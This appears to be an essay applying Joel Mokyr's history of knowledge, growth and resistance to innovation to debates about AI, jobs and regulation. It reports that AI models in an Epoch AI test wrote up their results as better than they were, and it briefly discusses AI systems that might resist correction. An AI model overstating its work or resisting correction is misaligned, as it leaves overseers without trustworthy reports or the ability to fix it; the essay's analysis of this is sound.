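Mokyr argues that growth lasted because people learned why their techniques worked. Before that, they had what he called "iron-making without metallurgy", a phrase the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences quotes. An AI system that gave correct answers without reasons could put people back in a similar position, with many more techniques but little knowledge of why each one worked.

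This objection needs qualifying, because propositional knowledge includes plain facts as well as explanations. When someone discovers a technique by trial and error, the fact that it works becomes a known regularity. A catalogue of new crystal structures also adds to propositional knowledge, even if nobody can say why a particular crystal is stable. Unexplained answers therefore widen the base a little, but they help people find the next technique much less than explanations do.

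A missing explanation can also stop people from using a technique. In the 1840s Ignaz Semmelweis, a doctor in Vienna, found that far fewer mothers died after childbirth when doctors washed their hands. He could not explain why, many doctors took the idea as an insult, and he left the city in disgrace. Sanitary measures became standard only in the late 1870s, after Pasteur's work on germs. People did adopt Jenner's vaccination, but could not extend it to other diseases. If people can verify an AI system's answer, they avoid Semmelweis's problem because they have good reason to act on it. But, like Jenner, they may still be unable to extend it to other problems.

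People might also stop looking for explanations. Daron Acemoglu, who won the economics prize in 2024, argues this in a May 2026 paper, according to 潮新闻's *AI给人类世界带来了什么，听听诺奖得主怎么说* (2026), a Chinese news report. A doctor who relies on AI for a diagnosis solves the case but learns less from it. If most professions do the same, general knowledge gradually disappears, and beyond a certain point more accurate AI leaves society worse off. This argument is theoretical and separate from Mokyr's history, but it challenges an assumption in the argument about access costs, that people who can find knowledge more easily will go on adding to it.

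### Two cases from 2026

Two results from autumn 2026 help to test the extension. Applying Mokyr's theory to them is this reference's own step, not his.

In early November the start-up Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, a long-open problem in quantum computing theory. Its research system, running an unreleased Anthropic model, found the proof on the third day of a run. The theorem implies that, on most random inputs, a quantum computer cannot answer yes-or-no questions about a body of data with exponentially fewer reads of the data than an ordinary computer needs. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, certified the proof. Human experts then went through it and understood it, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!* (2026).

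In Mokyr's terms, this adds to propositional knowledge, which includes mathematics that describes nature. The theorem is useful in much the same way as knowing that perpetual motion is impossible. Investors who did not know this wasted money on perpetual motion machines, and designers of quantum algorithms now know of one kind of speed-up not to look for. The Lean certificate was enough to establish that the result is tight, but a certificate only shows that a proof is correct. To learn ideas they could use on other problems, experts had to read and understand the proof the AI system had found, and that work widened the epistemic base.

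The proof also shows that "regurgitator" is the wrong word for AI. Nobody had proved the conjecture before, so the system had no proof to repeat. AI systems also solved other famous open problems in 2026. A new proof may combine known methods in a new way, but human mathematicians do that too, and Mokyr counts it as innovation.

The research group Epoch AI got a much weaker result in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), published in October. It asked AI models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they had not seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. The models' write-ups overstated what they had found. Two newer models that already knew of the human method did better but did not fully solve the task.

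A training method is prescriptive knowledge, and researchers often find that one works before they can say why. No tool like Lean can check whether a method works, so they must run experiments and report them honestly. For Mokyr's mechanism, the overstated write-ups are more worrying than the low scores, because an exaggerated result can lead people to believe in a regularity that doesn't exist. The newer models' difficulties suggest a different gap, between knowing about a technique and being able to carry it out, which skilled mechanics filled in 18th-century Britain. Epoch AI tested only one method, and newer models may soon do better. For now, the two cases suggest that AI speeds up the growth of knowledge most where people can easily check its answers.

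### Faster science and explosive growth

Mokyr's language can sound like support for forecasts of explosive growth. He told Aventine that science and technology may go on stimulating each other forever, and in the lecture he said that the loop "possibly diverges". But knowledge can grow without limit while its percentage growth rate falls. A simple model, which is not Mokyr's, shows how:

dΩ/dt = aλ^p

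dλ/dt = bΩ^q

Here Ω is propositional knowledge, λ is prescriptive knowledge, and a, b, p and q are all positive, so each kind of knowledge speeds up the other. If pq is less than 1, both grow forever but at a percentage rate that falls towards zero. If pq equals 1, both settle into growth at a steady percentage rate. If pq is greater than 1, growth keeps accelerating and, if the equations are taken literally, both become infinite in a finite time.

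The feedback is positive in all three cases. Koschnick's finding that inventors began to gain from science around 1740 suggests that q was above zero, but it isn't enough to determine which case we are in. According to *From stagnation to sustained growth*, incomes in Britain and Sweden have grown by around 1.5 per cent a year for 200 years, which looks most like the steady case. AI might raise p and q, but we can't estimate by how much from the history of telescopes and steam engines.

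Mokyr himself compares AI to the personal computer. In *Transcript from an interview with Joel Mokyr*, he recalls that he used his first IBM PC, in the early 1980s, as a word processor and never imagined watching films on it. He argues that people are slow to see what a radical invention will do. This is a good reason to expect surprises from AI, but it is not evidence about the growth rate.

When Aventine asked Mokyr to rank AI against earlier technologies, he said it would be "rash and irresponsible" to say how AI will change things. He compared the question to asking Thomas Newcomen, who built an early steam engine, how his invention would change the world. He did predict that AI will not create abundance, and said he would be quite happy if it kept society from deteriorating. Gordon could accept that prediction without giving up his own forecast. According to Российская газета's *Нобелевский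 лауреат Мокир* (2026), a Russian newspaper report from July, Mokyr also thinks technologies to reverse ageing would contribute more than AI if they succeed. He seems to see AI as one very important technology among several.

Forecasts of superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at almost everything, go beyond anything in Mokyr's history. In all his examples, people used the instruments and understood the results. If AI systems came to do both the science and the engineering, the feedback between them might no longer depend on scholars meeting mechanics. Mokyr's history gives no basis for estimating how fast knowledge would grow in that case, so it neither supports these forecasts nor rules them out.

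## The use of Mokyr against fears about jobs, regulation and AI risk

Optimists also use the history of industrialisation to answer people who fear AI. They argue that people feared earlier machines, that those machines made later generations much richer, and that the fear of AI is therefore probably a mistake too. On this view, rules that slow AI down mainly delay its benefits.

The clearest example that names Mokyr is Reason Foundation's *Nobel Prize winners make powerful case for optimism amid technological change* (2025), a commentary from a libertarian think tank in the United States. It gives a good short account of his history and then turns to today's "anti-tech backlash". It argues that readers should meet AI with optimism because "our early fears do not come to fruition". It doesn't oppose any particular AI rule, and it accepts that good government policy can help with the problems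 innovation brings. Marc Andreessen, whose manifesto lists Mokyr as a patron saint, is much less moderate. He writes that if people die because AI that could have saved them was slowed down, this is "a form of murder".

The commentary ends by quoting Mokyr, "there's no other way", in support of a society where people exchange ideas freely. The words match the end of his Marketplace interview, but the commentary doesn't mention that he was discussing people who "end up on the losing end of the stick" when technology changes. He called their losses the price of progress and recommended more flexible training, so that workers whose jobs disappear can switch to others.

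### Why people resist new machines

Optimists have good grounds for claiming Mokyr as an ally against people who block technology. His 1992 journal article *Technological Inertia in Economic History* divides the opponents of innovation into vested interests, whose assets a new technique threatens, and intellectuals who object on principle.

Craft guilds are one of Mokyr's main examples of vested interests. In *Innovation and Its Enemies*, Mokyr (1996) points out that many guilds began by doing useful things, such as training and insuring their members, but over time turned to protecting them from competition. They fixed prices, which stopped inventors from underselling others, and procedures, which stopped inventors from making the product more cheaply. They also limited who could join, which kept out people with fresh ideas. In 1855 the cabinetmakers' guild of Vienna sued Michael Thonet,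 who had invented a way to make furniture from bent wood, because he was not a registered cabinetmaker. The suit failed only when the court made his workshop an "Imperial privileged factory".

Mokyr sees the guilds as part of a general pattern, which he named Cardwell's Law after the British historian Donald Cardwell. In *Creative Forces* (1993), an article for Reason magazine, he argued that a society on its own is technologically creative only for short periods, because success tends to destroy the conditions that made it possible. People who have done well from one technology have firms, skills and political influence tied to it, and they use that influence to oppose whatever would replace it. The Netherlands in the 17th century and Britain in the early 19th both led the world and then lost their lead.

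Technology kept improving because Europe's states competed. Another country could take over when the leader stalled, and a ruler who suppressed an invention risked seeing a rival adopt it. Mokyr still reasoned this way when Aventine asked him about cuts to American science funding. He said innovation would move to other countries, primarily China, and perhaps slow down a little in the process.

Cardwell's Law gives optimists a serious argument about regulation. Companies and professions that stand to lose from AI may present their interests as public safety. A single set of global AI rules would also be risky, because no country would be left to continue developing the technology if the rules turned out to be bad. Mokyr was not writing about AI in 1993, but he warned that with unified laws everywhere, technological progress "could disappear altogether from our world". He also blamed environmentalists,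 product-liability lawyers and trade unionists for adding to the problem in the United States.

However, Cardwell's Law also applies to AI companies. If Mokyr is right, today's successful innovators are the most likely to block the next innovation. According to Chicago Booth Review, one of his current worries is whether rivals can still challenge dominant firms. A company that dominated AI might use safety rules to keep competitors out, or it might become powerful enough not to need the rules. Cardwell's Law is a good reason to ask who gains from a particular rule, but it does not show that AI would be better off with no rules.

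### Who decides whether to adopt a technology

Mokyr's work on resistance is less friendly to optimists when he discusses who should decide. He treats most resistance as rational, and wrote in 1996 that it may be "possibly even socially beneficial" as a source of stability. He set out the ways a society can decide on a new technique in a simple formula:

G = αG_M + βG_D + (1 − α − β)G_V

G is the society's overall decision rule. G_M is the market, where firms adopt whatever is profitable. G_D is a decision by some authorised group, such as a parliament, a panel of experts, a court, a dictator or a mob. G_V is a popular vote. The weights α and β can be read as the shares of cases that go to the market and to the authorised group, with the rest going to a vote. People therefore fight over the weights, and then over the decision on each technique.

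The choice between a market and a vote matters because people's influence in a market depends on how much they spend, while each person's vote counts equally. A technique can therefore be profitable even though most people would vote against it. The losers can refuse to buy the new product, but they can't stop others from buying it, so they try to make α smaller.

In *The Political Economy of Technological Change*, Mokyr (1997) writes that it is "by no means certain" that societies with a larger α innovate more. A libertarian might expect them to, but Mokyr points out that markets sometimes pass up a technology that needs very large investments or coordination between firms. He also thinks change can be too fast. American aircraft makers after the First World War kept redesigning their planes, which probably delayed a cheap, mass-produced model.

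In the same paper, Mokyr points out that some people who resist a technology want a different version of it. The market would choose one version, but they prefer another and use politics to get it. Mokyr was not discussing AI, but someone who wants companies to test AI systems before releasing them is usually in this position. Calling that person an enemy of progress ignores Mokyr's distinction between opposing a technology and wanting a different version of it.

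### What happened to jobs

Mokyr's most detailed work on fear of machines is *The History of Technological Anxiety and the Future of Economic Growth* (2015), written with the economic historians Vickers and Ziebarth. It examines three old worries: that machines will take people's jobs, that they will make work (or life without work) meaningless, and that invention will run out.

They found that the mass unemployment people feared during the Industrial Revolution did not happen. Machines could do only a limited number of things, and factories needed mechanics, supervisors and accountants. New products also created industries that economists of the time did not predict. The children of handloom weavers could become engineers or telegraph operators. More recent forecasts have also been wrong. In 1995 the writer Jeremy Rifkin approvingly quoted a union leader who expected that within 30 years,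 2 per cent of the world's workers might be enough to make everything people wanted.

Even the Luddites, who broke machines between 1811 and 1816, often had grievances other than mechanisation. In Nottingham they mostly objected to low wages and working practices. In Lancashire machines were a convenient target in disputes with employers. Workers clearly set out to slow mechanisation only in Yorkshire, where skilled men finished woollen cloth by hand.

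This supports the Reason Foundation's claim about early fears, but only if the fear is of permanent mass unemployment. Many workers were right to fear for their own livelihoods. Factories quickly wiped out handloom weaving and frame knitting after 1815, and the real incomes of most people who worked at home fell while factory wages rose. As Mokyr had explained in 1996, a mill owner who lost money on a waterwheel could buy a steam engine, but a middle-aged weaver could not buy new skills, and it was no comfort that his children would learn them easily.

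The 2015 paper also expresses less confidence about the future than optimists' use of it suggests. The machines of the Industrial Revolution could not reason, read or compare things. Mokyr and colleagues wrote that if AI and robotics continued to improve, it was "frighteningly plausible" that this time would be different. They still thought lasting mass unemployment was highly unlikely, partly because of comparative advantage. Even if machines were better than people at everything, people would be at less of a disadvantage in some tasks, so it would pay to leave those tasks to people.

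Comparative advantage guarantees that people have something useful to do, but not that the work pays enough to live on. The economics site Equitable Growth raised this problem in a reply to the paper. The reply, *Technological Progress Anxiety*, points out that earlier machines replaced backs, eyes and hands, whereas newer ones replace brains. Its title also refers to "peak horse". Horses could still do some work after engines arrived, but engines made most of them worth less than their feed. Mokyr and his co-authors partly accepted the point about pay, saying that some workers might need income redistribution and that governments might have to provide food, housing, education and health care.

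Mokyr is now more dismissive of the fear. When Aventine asked in 2025 whether AI would be different, he cited this paper and said the answer is "basically: No". He expects a shortage of workers, because populations are ageing, people work fewer hours over a lifetime, and rich countries can no longer fill the gap by bringing more women into paid work. He may well be right about the total number of jobs, but a shortage of nurses does little for a 55-year-old translator. His answer leaves out the redistribution that the paper called for, so an optimist who quotes only the interview gives an incomplete version of his view.

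### Who gained from industrialisation

Of Mokyr's qualifications, optimists most often omit the timing of the gains. Mokyr told Cowen on Conversations with Tyler that British living standards in 1840 were probably not much better than in 1760. Some groups gained and others lost, and many people had moved to cities where conditions were terrible. He said the Industrial Revolution was not obviously good for the people who lived through it, but was "very good for their grandchildren."

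The estimates in the 2015 paper are similarly bleak. By one, wages in the mid-1850s were less than 30 per cent above their level in the 1780s. Mokyr's own earlier estimate was that consumption grew by well under half a per cent a year between the late 1810s and the late 1840s. Voth found that workers earned the modest rise in wages by working longer hours in more dangerous and unhealthy workplaces. By many estimates, wages took longer than an average working lifetime to catch up with productivity.

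Daron Acemoglu and his fellow laureate Simon Johnson read this history as a warning. In *Power and Progress* (2023) they argue that new technology has often benefited a few people and done little for everyone else. In a review for the TLS (2024), the economist Paul Seabright calls the book a "broadside" against techno-optimism. Acemoglu and Johnson think the outcome depends on who chooses the technology and how society responds to it. In their account, British workers shared in the gains only once they could organise and press for reform, and once newer industries such as the railways created better work. They want AI developers to be more accountable and research to aim at tools that make workers more useful.

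Carl Benedikt Frey, an economist at Oxford, focuses on political power in *The Technology Trap* (2019). Before the Industrial Revolution, rulers often blocked machines that replaced workers, for fear of riots. The British government eventually took the manufacturers' side, made machine-breaking a capital crime and sent troops against the Luddites. The workers who lost their trades had no vote, so they could not stop the change. Today's workers can vote, and Frey warns that they may block automation if they don't share in its benefits.

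Frey and Mokyr therefore agree that resistance can stop progress. Mokyr suggested in 1996 that modern welfare systems partly serve to compensate the losers from industrial change. He and Frey disagree more about emphasis than about what happened. His disagreement with Acemoglu and Johnson is deeper because it concerns why the gains eventually spread. The 2015 paper attributes this mostly to new products and new kinds of job, which would have come without any political struggle, while Acemoglu and Johnson attribute much of it to workers' growing power. The dates are inconclusive. Wages were already rising before most urban working men got the vote in 1867, which favours Mokyr, but Parliament had legalised trade unions in 1824 and begun to regulate factories well before 1867.

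The optimists' best reply is that workers in 1840 should be compared with how they would have lived without the new machines, not with workers in 1760. Mokyr told Cowen that Britain's population grew very fast in these years because birth rates rose, and that having more children to feed held living standards down. Without new technology, the same population growth might have made people poorer. If so, slowing the adoption of machines would have hurt the workers of 1840 as well as their grandchildren.

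This is a strong reply to anyone who thinks Britain should have kept the handloom, but a weaker argument against helping the weavers, because Britain could have adopted the machines and also supported the people they displaced. Rich countries can afford this support far more easily now. Mokyr and his co-authors reached the same conclusion, writing that the coming transition "will require public policy", unlike the early ones, which went ahead with little government support.

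### Slow institutions and fast technology

Mokyr adds that institutions need time to adjust to new technology, which makes the comparison with earlier machines less reassuring. He told Marketplace that technology used to change slowly enough for institutions to adjust, and that "it all worked out reasonably well". If it changes very quickly, they fall behind and "societies could be in trouble". Britain had decades to learn to regulate factories and clean up its cities, and many people still suffered badly in the meantime. Optimists who expect AI to change the economy within a few years can't also assume that institutions will have as long to adapt as they did in the 19th century.

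Mokyr is particularly worried about who will control the technology. He said in the same interview that if technology improves and institutions do not, more and more power will go to people who will probably misuse it. In a 2025 interview with the Israeli newspaper Haaretz, he said, "I'm not sure democracy will survive, but I'm sure technological advances will." He pointed out that Newton and Galileo did not live in democracies, and that China makes electric cars and solar panels in enormous numbers. When the interviewer asked whether he would want his daughters to live in an advanced but undemocratic world, he said he would not, but he was not sure he could prevent it.

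Mokyr is confident that technology will keep improving, but much less confident that people will live under governments they can remove, so his optimism is a strange argument to use against people who fear AI. Someone who wants AI rules to protect democracy is responding to a danger that Mokyr also sees.

Even so, he does not want to slow down. In November 2026 he told the Chicago Booth Review podcast that AI investment looks like "something of a speculative bubble", but that this is not abnormal. According to the podcast's summary, he thinks a reckoning is likely and that people should move faster anyway, because climate change and ageing are urgent. A bubble can ruin investors and still leave something useful, as the British railway boom of the 1840s did.

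So optimists can fairly cite Mokyr against a general slowdown. But faster technological change also widens the gap he fears between technology and institutions, unless institutions speed up too. He seems to think delay would do more harm than the gap. That is a judgement about climate, demography and politics today, and people who accept his history can reasonably weigh those harms differently.

### Whether the history applies to AI risk

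Mokyr told Aventine that humanity faces several "extremely dangerous existential problems", and named climate change, government debt and demographic change. He did not name AI, which he hopes will help prevent the worst effects of all three. He also told Marketplace that he does not share the "apocalyptic view" that AI will replace the human race.

These statements are good evidence of what Mokyr believes, but his historical research does not establish them. It deals with tools that people operated. A power loom could injure a child, but it had no goals, and a worker could stop it by disconnecting it from the engine. Researchers who worry about catastrophic AI risk have in mind systems that pursue goals their operators did not intend and act to prevent correction. Nothing in the history of steam engines or vaccines resembles this, so that history is little help in estimating how likely it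 is.

Mokyr's closest cases to AI risk are inventions such as leaded petrol, which did unexpected damage. He trusts later inventions to repair such damage, but this depends on people noticing the harm in time and still being able to act. Leaded petrol went on sale in 1923, and the last country stopped selling it for cars in 2021. People could take almost a century to fix the problem because the damage, though very serious, did not stop them from fixing it. They might not have that long with an AI system that resisted correction.

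The record of mistaken fears about technology is also weak evidence against the risk of extinction. If an earlier technology had wiped out humanity, nobody would be here to record it, so any surviving society will find that past fears of extinction were wrong.

Mokyr's own work contains a better historical argument for concern, based on rivalry between states. In the 1993 article he called this rivalry "a knife-edged point", because too little leads to stagnation but "too much could lead to catastrophe". The competition that produced so many inventions between 1850 and 1914 ended in the First World War. The 2015 paper gives an earlier example from 1765, when William Mildmay accepted that machines might destroy the need for labour but recommended them anyway because other nations would otherwise outcompete Britain. Mokyr and his co-authors compare this kind of reasoning to a prisoner's dilemma,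 in which each side would be foolish to hold back even if everyone ends up worse off. If an AI system were dangerous in the way some researchers fear, the competition that once protected inventors from hostile rulers would make it harder for any one country to stop building it.
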